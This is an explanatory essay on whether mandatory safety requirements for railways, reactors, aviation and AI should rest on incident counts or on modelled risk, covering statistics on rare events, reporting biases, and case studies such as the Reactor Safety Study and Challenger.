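# Incidents or Modelled Risk as Grounds for Mandatory Safety Requirements

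## What does it mean to justify a requirement by incidents or by a model?

Regulators of dangerous technologies have to justify making a protection compulsory, and they usually do so in one of two ways. They show that a failure keeps happening, or they cite a calculation that it will happen too often or do too much damage when it does. Regulators of aircraft, reactors, railways and chemical plants have used both arguments. Lawmakers now face the same choice over advanced AI, which has a short record of failures and whose most feared accidents have no precedent.

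Positive train control is the American system for braking trains automatically. According to *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), it should prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch in the wrong position. The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States and can recommend safety measures but not impose them. One argument for requiring the system is based on past accidents: NTSB (2021) reported that the agency had investigated 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that the system would have prevented.

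A regulator could make the other argument before any accident has happened. An analyst estimates how many red signals trains meet in a year, how often a driver misses one, and how often another train stands on the track just beyond it. Multiplying these gives the expected number of collisions per year, and if that number is too high, the railway must fit the brakes. An argument like this, from a calculated probability and severity of failure, is called a modelled case, while an argument from failures that have already happened is called an incident-driven case.

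### Safeguards, incidents and risk

A safeguard is a device, procedure or restriction meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm, such as automatic braking on trains. Automatic braking becomes a requirement, or mandate, once the law obliges railways to adopt it. An incident is a reported event in which a system failed or behaved unsafely, whether or not it did harm. A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could have under slightly different conditions. If a train runs a red signal and stops ten metres short of the train ahead, that is a near miss, and it is also an incident if somebody reports it. Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred, measured in units such as train-miles, flight hours or reactor-years. Ten collisions in a million train-miles is a thousand times the rate of ten in a billion.

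Risk is the awkward word. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to define it, and that after four years the committee gave up. A common engineering definition, which appears in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, is the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought the multiplication misleading. They proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? An answer is a table. Each line holds a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of lines:

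$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one hazard causes a hundred accidents a year, each of which kills one person, and that another has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of killing 10,000 people at once. Multiplying probability by consequence gives a hundred expected deaths a year for both. Kaplan and Garrick's table lists probability and consequence separately, so the two hazards look very different in it, and a regulator has good reasons to treat them differently.

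Kaplan and Garrick also separated risk from hazard, which is the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, and crossing it in a liner carries a small one, because the liner is a safeguard. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero, so the fact that some risk remains doesn't by itself justify another requirement.

### What a full modelled case contains

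An expert who puts the chance of disaster at 10% without describing how it would happen has not made a full case, and neither has someone who vividly describes how a system might fail without estimating how likely that is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that both scenarios and estimates are needed, because estimates alone cannot give a comprehensive picture and scenarios alone cannot help anyone weigh a risk against a cost.

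The scenarios come first, and the list has to be complete, or at least contain everything important, but no real list is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 calculation of the risk from nuclear accidents, were worried about the accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a line to the table for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. There is always some evidence about that probability, because no such accident has happened in all the years of operation so far. (If one had, analysts would have given it its own line.) They also pointed out that whatever a country builds instead of reactors will have unforeseen accidents too. This is a reasonable answer for a technology with thousands of operating years behind it. For a technology with a few years of use and a new design every few months, the "other" line may account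 for most of the risk, and any estimate of its probability is close to a guess.

Each scenario then needs a probability and a measure of harm. For an accident that has never happened, the probability can't be an observed frequency. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which they calibrate against a lottery. Giving a statement a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A one-time event can have a probability in this sense, such as a single mission to Mars, an example Kaplan used later.

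Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), call it meaningless to estimate the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. Kaplan and Garrick had answered the same objection decades earlier, writing that with insufficient data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Both views have merit, because someone can honestly express their confidence as a probability that is still too weak a basis for binding a company by law.

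So the analyst must also state how uncertain the number is. Kaplan and Garrick asked for a family of curves instead of a single estimate. For a given level of damage, the curves might show that the analyst is 90% confident that accidents at least that bad happen no more than once in 10,000 years. A regulator who sees only the best estimate cannot tell a well-supported figure from a guess.

That leaves the effect of the safeguard itself. Kaplan and Garrick's three questions do not mention it, but it follows from their view of decisions. Nobody can call a risk acceptable in isolation, they argued, only in comparison with the costs, benefits and risks of the other options. The analyst therefore has to answer the three questions twice, once for the railway as it is and once for the railway with automatic brakes. If the brakes change only the probabilities, from $p_i$ to $p_i'$, the expected harm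 per year falls by

$\sum_i (p_i - p_i')\,x_i$

and the regulator can set this figure beside the annual price of the brakes. (The sum is convenient, but it merges the hundred small accidents with the one vast one again, which is why Kaplan and Garrick urged caution with any single number.)

### What incidents leave open

Incidents supply part of the same table. One collision proves that the scenario is possible and shows how bad it can be, and a count of collisions combined with exposure gives a frequency. But no count contains the second table, the one with the safeguard in place.

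Even the NTSB's figure, which seems to avoid this problem because it counts preventable accidents, relies on a small model within an incident-driven case. To class an accident as preventable, an investigator has to reason about what would have happened if the same train had approached the same signal with a working system on board. For a missed signal, this reasoning is short and hardly anyone would dispute it.

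In other cases the reasoning takes more steps, and it can go wrong in at least two ways. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of Danish research into industrial accidents. He found that in disasters such as the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, people in separate departments had each been saving time and money in their own work, and together they had weakened the defences against an accident. An ordinary slip then triggered it. If a safeguard had prevented that particular slip, something else would very likely have triggered the accident later. Rasmussen also warned that people tend to use up a wider margin of safety when they are given one, citing radar and anti-lock car brakes. If the new equipment also leaves them less room to recover from a mistake, it may even make things worse. A count of preventable accidents can therefore overstate the benefit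 of a safeguard, though it can also understate it because investigators do not examine every accident.

When accidents are common, a regulator can impose a requirement and see whether their number falls, though only after companies have paid for it. For rare accidents, the comparison hardly works. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), which examined rules for pipelines, offshore drilling and other industries, found the effect of such rules inherently difficult to assess because the catastrophes they target are rare. Near misses are more common, and the study encouraged regulators to track them, but it cautioned that they may not correlate closely enough with major accidents to support enforceable safety targets.

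### Between the two routes

Most real arguments combine incidents and models to some degree. Rasmussen sorted hazards by how often they cause accidents and how large the accidents are, and found that a different way of managing risk had developed for each group. Injuries at work are frequent and small, so safety managers rely on statistics. Air crashes, hotel fires and train collisions are larger and rarer, and engineers improve the design in response to the latest major accident. Society demands that reactor meltdowns be so rare that engineers cannot design from experience, so they rely on predictive models instead. Even these models rest partly on observation. Operators can measure how often a single pump or valve fails, but they must calculate the chance that all the defences fail together, using diagrams such as fault trees and event trees.

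Test results fall somewhere between incidents and models. A test of whether an AI model can write working attack code is a real observation, but of a staged situation. Touzet and colleagues stress that such a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output, because it measures neither likelihood nor harm. To get from the score to a risk, someone still has to estimate who would use the code, against which targets, and what damage would follow.

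Expert judgement is closer to modelling than to incident evidence, and its quality varies greatly. In a paper on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell notes that qualitative assessments usually describe a risk with adjectives, such as "small" or bigger than some other risk. Such descriptions are little use to a regulator who has to compare the risk with a cost. Touzet and colleagues want experts to give numbers through a structured procedure that includes calibration, a check of how well the experts' stated confidence matches the facts.

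An argument's position on this scale depends on how much it relies on observed failures and how much on inference about failures no one has observed. The scale does not rank arguments by quality, because a count of incidents with no exposure figure can be worse evidence than a careful model of a well-understood machine.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator using either kind of evidence can require a safeguard that proves useless or omit one that proves necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, calls the AI version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

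How much harm each mistake does depends on the kind of accident. Suppose a safeguard would halve the deaths from the invented hazard that kills a hundred people a year, one at a time. If the regulator omits it, each year of delay leads to about fifty avoidable deaths, but those deaths also provide evidence within the year for changing course. If the regulator requires something useless, the death toll doesn't fall and the companies paying for it will protest that it isn't working, so this mistake also becomes visible fairly soon.

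For the hazard with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of killing 10,000 people, a year's delay in requiring the safeguard again means fifty more deaths on average. But the chance of getting through ten years with no accident is about 90% without the safeguard and about 95% with it. Because a decade without an accident is likely either way, the regulator learns almost nothing from one, and may not correct the omission until 10,000 people are dead. The opposite mistake is just as hard to detect and gets less attention. A useless safeguard can stay in force for decades at full cost while people credit it with the absence of disasters.

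*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds a reason to fear delay. When an AI system is connected to power grids and other critical systems, a failure can spread from one to the next, so the harm from waiting often multiplies, while the burden of extra precautions often grows linearly. This argument depends on how tightly the systems are connected, and precautions have downsides beyond their price. Kaplan and Garrick observed that the same money might reduce risk much more if spent on car safety or drinking water, so by that reasoning a useless safeguard can also lead to deaths that the money could have prevented.

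Casper and colleagues conclude that setting the bar for evidence too high leads regulators to neglect unprecedented harms in particular. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth. The position they criticise is closer to their own than the dispute suggests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* calls for a high standard of evidence when policy is "highly committal", which leaves room for requirements that commit a country to little. Casper and colleagues want regulators to begin with measures that help people identify and study the risks, and a duty to report incidents would be one. If it proved useless, the loss would mostly be paperwork, and in the meantime it would produce some of the evidence that both sides say they lack.

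## What can a count of incidents prove?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a railway has had three collisions in a year, over 10 million train-miles. Dividing the events by the exposure gives an observed rate of 0.3 collisions per million train-miles. The true rate is the average the railway would have if it ran the same trains on the same tracks for ever. It may be quite different from the observed rate, because collisions depend partly on luck. The same railway, run in the same way, might have had one collision that year, or five.

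Statisticians usually describe this kind of luck with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If the average is $\mu$ events a year, the probability of seeing exactly $x$ of them is

$P(x) = \dfrac{e^{-\mu}\mu^x}{x!}$

An analyst who has only the count must infer which averages could plausibly have produced it. For three collisions, the lowest plausible average is about 0.6, because a railway with that average would see three or more in only 2.5% of years. The highest is about 8.8, because three or fewer would then occur in only 2.5% of years. These limits form a 95% interval, which means that intervals calculated this way contain the true average at least 95% of the time. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives the limits below.

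| Events observed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.77 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 13.06 |

The analyst divides both limits by the exposure to get an interval for the rate. Epidemiologists do the same for rare diseases, as StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval* explains. For the railway, the interval is 0.06 to 0.88 collisions per million train-miles, so the upper limit is fourteen times the lower. If the regulator required automatic brakes on any railway with a true rate above 0.5, these three collisions would not be enough to show whether this railway had to have them.

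Trends in small counts are just as uncertain. If the railway has six collisions the next year, a newspaper can truthfully report that collisions have doubled. But if the expected number of collisions were the same in both years, a total of nine would split six to three, or more unevenly, about half the time.

More data narrows the interval, though what matters is the number of events and not the exposure itself. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked this out for self-driving cars at RAND, an American research institute. To know a failure rate to within a fraction $\delta$ of its value, with 95% confidence, an analyst has to observe about

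$x = \left(\dfrac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2$

failures. A precision of 20% takes 96 of them, and 10% takes four times as many. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the year Kalra and Paddock used as their benchmark. A fleet of self-driving cars with the same death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before it had killed 96 people, which would take 100 cars about 400 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Safer cars would need even longer. This is an awkward property of incident-driven cases in general, because the evidence becomes precise only after the accidents that the regulator hoped to prevent.

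### What a clean record is worth

Often there are no failures to count. Suppose a regulator wants a device to fail no more than once in 10,000 uses, and the manufacturer has tested it $n$ times without a failure. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

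$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$p \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

This is the rule of three. (The table's upper limit for zero events is 3.69 rather than 3 because the table leaves 2.5% at each end, while the rule puts the whole 5% at the top.) Setting $3/n$ equal to one in 10,000 gives 30,000 trials without a failure. Running only 10,000 would not be enough, because a device that fails three times as often as the regulator allows would still get through them without a failure about 5% of the time, and a device exactly at the limit would do so about 37% of the time. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

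Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients. The guide also tells reviewers to ask first how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect and how long they followed the patients, because it may have occurred without being detected. The rule gives only a ceiling on how common the side effect is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use the rule when they assign a frequency to a side effect discovered only after the drug went on sale. Treating this ceiling as the frequency can make a rare effect look more common than it is. If 3,000 patients took the drug in trials and none had the effect, the ceiling is one in 1,000, even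 if the true figure is one in a million.

The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one easy test 30,000 times gives evidence closer to that from one trial than from 30,000 independent ones.

For rare catastrophes, the record needed to prove safety quickly becomes too long to be practical. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a plant has less than a 1% chance of disaster each year, its owner would need about 300 years without one. Three hundred plants could provide that record in a year, but only if they were similar enough for their records to be pooled. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at the same confidence level, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous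 mode without a death. That record could not rule out a death rate more than 200 times the human one. Nobody thought the cars were that dangerous, but that judgement was based on engineering and the record of minor crashes, and hardly at all on the absence of deaths.

Challenger's nine successful launches were even weaker evidence. On their own, they could not rule out a failure probability as high as 28% per launch.

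### How counts mislead

Everything so far assumes a complete count and known exposure, but it is unusual to have both in practice. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require them to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. If a company has twice as many crashes as its rival but its cars drive ten times as far, it may be the safer of the two.

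The count also depends on the cars' equipment. Some cars send crash data to their maker almost at once, while makers of other cars may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A company with better monitoring can therefore appear to have a worse safety record. Several reports may also describe the same crash, so NHTSA warns that the total number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

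A regulator can fix the lack of exposure data, at some cost to the companies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) urged NHTSA in 2026 to require standardised reporting of miles travelled. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, had already pooled mileage data from several carmakers to evaluate driver-assistance systems and found the method feasible. Without such data, two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same crash reports, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

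This problem is harder for drug regulators, because nobody knows exactly how many people took a drug or how many fell ill without reporting it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns users that they cannot use its database of suspected side effects to calculate how often those effects occur.

Better reporting can increase the number of recorded incidents even when safety is improving. Between 2009 and 2010, the number of errors that American air traffic controllers reported rose by more than half. Their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reasonably attributed most of the increase to automated detection and a voluntary scheme that let controllers report their own mistakes without punishment, both of which it had just introduced. If the true number of errors falls from 1,000 to 800 while the share that controllers report rises from 40% to 80%, reports increase from 400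 to 640, a rise of 60%, even though errors have fallen by a fifth.

The explanation was also convenient for the agency, and the auditors accepted only part of it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) linked the increase partly to a rise in actual errors. The Japan Times' *U.S. air traffic control errors spike* (2013) adds that reported errors had risen by 95% at the facility that handles traffic into Washington's three main airports. So for more than two years the public had a count that had risen by half and two competing explanations, but the count alone could not distinguish between them. To do that, an investigator needs a measure that the reporting scheme does not affect, such as radar records checked in the same way before and after the change.

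Even where reporting is well established, much goes unreported. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compared a survey of 539 European-based pilots with an earlier one of Australian-based pilots. Among the Europeans, 84% trusted their airline's "just culture", a policy of not punishing honest mistakes, and 33% admitted to not reporting or under-reporting safety information. Among the Australians, the figures were 57% and 53%. Two surveys cannot establish that trust caused the difference, but if it did, an airline could raise its count of reported incidents simply by treating its pilots better.

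Unreported incidents are probably not a random sample of all incidents. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analysed 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that how often pilots report an incident depends on the kind of error behind it. Incidents that began with a pilot's bad decision yielded the fewest lessons. A regulator who ranks hazards by the number of reports may therefore give the lowest rank to the errors people are most reluctant to admit.

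Journalists choose which facts to emphasize. *Controller Errors Increased 51 Percent in 2010*, an article in the aviation magazine *Flying*, points out that the *Washington Post* covered the rise in controller errors but left the new reporting policy to its last paragraph. Publicity can also change the data, since people who have read about a side effect are more likely to report one. The FDA lists publicity among the factors that influence whether people report an event. A burst of reports after a famous accident is therefore weak evidence that such accidents are becoming more common. Databases of AI incidents compiled from the news have the same problem.

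Counts can also make a useless safeguard look effective. Imagine 100 road junctions, each with a true average of three crashes a year. By luck alone, about eight of them will have six or more crashes in a given year, averaging 6.6. If the council puts a useless sign at each of those eight, the junctions will have about three crashes each the following year, because that is their true average. Crashes there will have fallen by more than half, and the council will probably credit the signs. This effect, called regression to the mean, appears whenever somebody chooses where to act based on where recent numbers were worst.

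Real evaluations have made this mistake. Britain's national speed camera programme placed cameras at sites with bad records. According to TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data*, when the programme's evaluators allowed for regression to the mean at a small, not necessarily representative subset of the sites, the apparent reduction in fatal and serious collisions shrank from 50% to 20%. A 20% reduction is still worth having, but a ministry that weighed the cameras' cost against the first figure would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of two and a half. Transport Scotland found that its own annual bulletin, which covered more than 400 camera sites, had compared the years before and after installation without allowing for regression to the mean or the general trend in accidents.

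Regulators are especially prone to this error because they tend to act after bad years. After a cluster of accidents, safety will usually improve whether or not a new requirement caused the improvement. The best way to avoid the error is to compare the sites or companies that had to adopt the safeguard with similar ones that had equally bad years but did not have to adopt it.

### Do small incidents predict large ones?

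Because serious accidents are too rare to count, safety managers have long hoped to count minor ones instead. The best-known version of this idea is the accident triangle of Herbert Heinrich, an American who worked in industrial insurance in the early twentieth century. The triangle has a few serious injuries at the top, more minor injuries below them, and many accidents that hurt nobody at the base. Readers often assume that these proportions are fixed. If they were, counting minor incidents would solve most of the statistical problems above. A company could count thousands of them and multiply by a known ratio to estimate its risk of disaster. It could also reduce that risk by preventing minor incidents.

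The ratio can hold only if minor and serious accidents have the same causes. People who trip on stairs mostly bruise themselves and occasionally die, so a count of bruises is a fair guide to deaths on stairs. But an oil refinery can prevent nearly all of its trips and cuts with handrails and gloves without changing its chance of exploding. Total injuries then fall, so the manager's figures improve even though the ratio of serious to minor accidents has risen.

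Small leaks of oil and gas are a better indicator than cuts and bruises, but Norway's offshore oil industry shows that counting them is not enough. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) describes a regulator with an excellent reputation and a long-term fall in risk factors such as these leaks. Norway had not had a rig disaster since 1980, when the Alexander L. Kielland capsized and killed 123 people. But in November 2004 there was a potentially disastrous incident on the Snorre A platform, and in May 2010 gas surged up a well in the Gullfaks field. According to the paper, only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe at Gullfaks. The paper also found strikingly similar failures behind both events in how the operating company managed information and shared it with its suppliers. A count of small leaks would not detect such failures.

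Two near misses are evidence against a fixed ratio, but leaks are still relevant to explosions because escaping gas is one of the steps towards an explosion. The near misses also suggest that a regulator should count only those small incidents that are precursors, meaning that they complete some of the steps of a known accident sequence. The National Academies' doubts about basing safety targets on near misses apply more strongly to injuries such as sprained ankles, which are not precursors.

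A low accident rate can lead a regulator to inspect an industry less, as it did before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. As operators restarted a processing unit, liquid overfilled a tower and flammable vapour escaped through a vent system that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, killing 15 contract workers and injuring 170 other people. Many of the victims were in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent. Glavan and Palaneeswaran (2015), in *Consequence-Based Decision Making in a Risk-Based Regulated Regime*, report that the federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had carried out fewer process safety inspections than expected, both because it was short of qualified inspectors and because it had concluded that petrochemical companies had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing.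 When OSHA audited the refinery after the explosion, it found more than 300 violations.

OSHA's conclusion about accident frequency may well have been correct, but it was a poor guide to where inspectors should go. Process safety inspections exist to prevent explosions, and frequency across the whole industry mostly reflected ordinary accidents. Texas City doesn't make a good case for modelling either. A company rule called for trailers to stand 350 feet away, and BP's staff overrode it with their own risk assessment. Glavan and Palaneeswaran write that the assessors did not understand how a vapour cloud explodes in a space crowded with equipment, and that they started from the location they wanted.

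### What a single incident proves

Even without statistics, one properly investigated incident can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happens. BP's hazard analysis for the unit did not include an overfilled tower as a scenario before 2005, but later analyses had to include it.

A single incident leaves the probability of the failure almost unknown. One collision in a year is compatible with a railway that averages five or more a year, or one every 40 years. Analysts can narrow this range by starting from an earlier estimate and revising it in light of the incident, a method known as Bayesian updating.

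Knowing how an accident happened can help a regulator more than knowing a precise rate, because it shows what a safeguard would have to do. In an example from Sabel and colleagues, General Motors installed an airbag that worked as its supplier intended, but a faulty ignition switch turned it off just as the car crashed. The total number of road deaths could never have revealed this, since the switch caused only a few of the tens of thousands of deaths, and a test of the airbag alone would have found nothing wrong. Tracing the sequence of events in one wrecked car would have shown that the switch could disable the airbag and needed to be replaced. General Motors took about a decade to identify the problem.

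Proving what caused an incident takes an investigation, not just a report. If a patient falls ill after taking a drug, the cause may be the drug, the disease it was meant to treat, or another medicine, and the FDA adds reports to its database without requiring proof of which one. NHTSA looks through its crash reports for signs of a defect and then opens an investigation, which may end in a recall. It does not use the reports to rank manufacturers.

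## How is a probability of failure modelled, and how far can it be trusted?

When an accident is too rare to count, engineers can break it into smaller failures that are common enough to count, then combine the records of those failures into a probability for the accident. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment.

### A worked example

The fuel in a nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after the reaction has stopped, so the plant has to keep cooling it. Imagine a reactor whose cooling pumps run on electricity from the grid, with two diesel generators as a backup. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

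The analyst starts with an initiating event, a disturbance that the plant has to survive. Here the event is a grid failure, which has a frequency of 0.1 per year. The analyst then draws an event tree, which branches at each safeguard into success and failure. The first safeguard succeeds if at least one of the two generators starts. If neither starts, the operators must restore power before the fuel overheats, which is the second safeguard. The core melts only if both safeguards fail.

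Each branch needs a probability. The plant may never have lost both generators at once, so the analyst works that one out with a fault tree, which runs backwards from a failure to its causes. Backup power fails only if generator A and generator B both fail. A generator fails if its starter motor fails or its fuel valve sticks. Where any one cause is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities (which is accurate when they are small), and where every cause is necessary, the analyst multiplies them. If the starter fails in 6 attempts out of 1,000 and the valve in 4, a generator fails about once in 100 attempts. The probability that both fail is then

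$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$

Suppose the operators run out of time on one occasion in ten. The frequency of the whole sequence, from grid failure to melted core, is

$0.1 \times 0.0001 \times 0.1 = 0.000001$

or one in a million per year. Other initiating events have their own trees. A large cooling pipe might break once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling might fail on one such occasion in 1,000, which adds another one in a million. In general, if initiating event $j$ has frequency $f_j$ and the safeguards against it fail with probabilities $q_{j1}$, $q_{j2}$ and so on, the total is

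$F = \sum_j f_j \, q_{j1} \, q_{j2} \cdots$

This total is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-melting accidents per reactor-year. For the invented reactor it is two in a million.

The formula is only right if each $q$ is the probability that a safeguard fails given everything that has already gone wrong. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumed that the failure of one generator has no bearing on the other. But both may draw on the same contaminated fuel, or stand in the same flooded basement. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both. Each generator still fails once in 100 attempts, but the probability of losing both is now

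$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$

which is eleven times higher than before. The core damage frequency rises from two in a million to about twelve in a million, although no component has become less reliable.

The same assumption affects whether a requirement is justified. Adding a third identical generator makes a complete loss of backup power 100 times less likely if the generators fail independently, but only 7% less likely if the common cause is included. A regulator who relied on the first calculation to order every plant to buy a third generator would reduce the risk very little.

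Common causes of failure are easy to miss because many of them don't appear on an engineering drawing. In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (2018), Miller, a British safety consultant, points out that the safeguards on an oil or gas plant may share a budget, a maintenance policy and a safety culture, and that one incompetent technician may have worked on several of them. Miller found that analysts often multiply the safeguards' probabilities of failure as if the failures were independent.

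### The Reactor Safety Study

Before anyone had built such trees for a reactor, estimates of its accident probability rested on expert opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a government laboratory calculated in 1957 that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, polled experts and estimated the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

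In 1972 the commission started a proper calculation under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. Sixty people worked on it for three years. They used event trees to define thousands of possible accident sequences, and fault trees, with data on pumps, pipes, valves and human error, to estimate how often each safety system would fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation by then, published the result.

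NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 per year for the hundred reactors expected in the United States by 1980. American reactors of the kind it studied had then run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record alone could show only that melts were rarer than about one in 67 reactor-years. The study's estimate was about 300 times lower than that limit, and the support for the difference came entirely from its event trees and fault trees.

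The analysts estimated that their probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. They conceded that nobody could prove they had found every important accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the result much. The summary, the part most people read, compared reactors with more familiar dangers. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people at any of the hundred plants was about as likely as a meteor killing that many in an American town.

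After two years of controversy, the NRC asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the study understated the uncertainty (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the estimate might be right and that there was no way to measure whether it was.

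An estimate for control rods shows how much could depend on a single assumption. Control rods stop the nuclear reaction by sliding into the core, and the analysts needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred makes the other two rods fail as well, three fail together once in a million. The analysts treated these two figures as the ends of a range and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and could find no good reason to prefer either average.

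They preferred an estimate based on an actual fault. Operators testing a reactor in Germany had found that its shutdown system did not work, which was one such failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. With monthly tests, a fault like this goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. That gives two weeks out of action in 659 years, or about 6 parts in 100,000, which is four to five times the study's figure for the same failure.

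Some of the study's errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The analysts gave no credit for people who improvise during an accident, as the staff at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire, and they often chose cautious values where the data were thin. Other problems made reactors look too safe, including common causes of failure, missing scenarios, and the decision to study two reactors in detail and apply the results to 98 others, some of which lacked equipment that the two had. Consultants who replied for the industry thought the study had overestimated the risk overall. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concludes that the average estimate was most likely twelve times too high, but also that the error bars were thirteen times too small. The study's defenders and critics therefore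 agreed that it had claimed too much precision.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and announced that it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable (NRC, 1979). Its staff could still use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a regulatory decision.

### What Three Mile Island showed

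Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a small leak, its operators made mistakes, and much of the core melted. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident saved the report's reputation. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator error contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown. The year before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

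The accident was much weaker evidence about the total. If the true frequency were one in 20,000, the chance of at least one core melt in 659 reactor-years would be about 3%. If it were five times higher, at the top of the study's range, the chance would be about 15%. One melt in 659 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate between roughly one in 25,000 and one in 120. The study's figure is just inside the low end of that interval. Three Mile Island made higher estimates more believable but did not refute the original one. The reactor that melted was also not one of the two the team had analysed in detail.

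### One in 100 or one in 100,000

People's estimates of how likely the same machine is to fail can differ by a factor of 1,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at roughly one in 100, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. Feynman observed that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

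Challenger was lost on its tenth flight. The chance of losing it within ten flights was about 10% by the engineers' figure and one in 10,000 by the managers'. The loss was therefore nearly a thousand times more probable if the engineers were right. Counting the rest of the fleet's flights would raise both chances but hardly change the ratio. The accident discredited the managers' estimate about as decisively as a single accident can, because that estimate was so low. It didn't show that the engineers' figure of one in 100 per flight was correct, since one in 20 fits a loss on the tenth flight even better.

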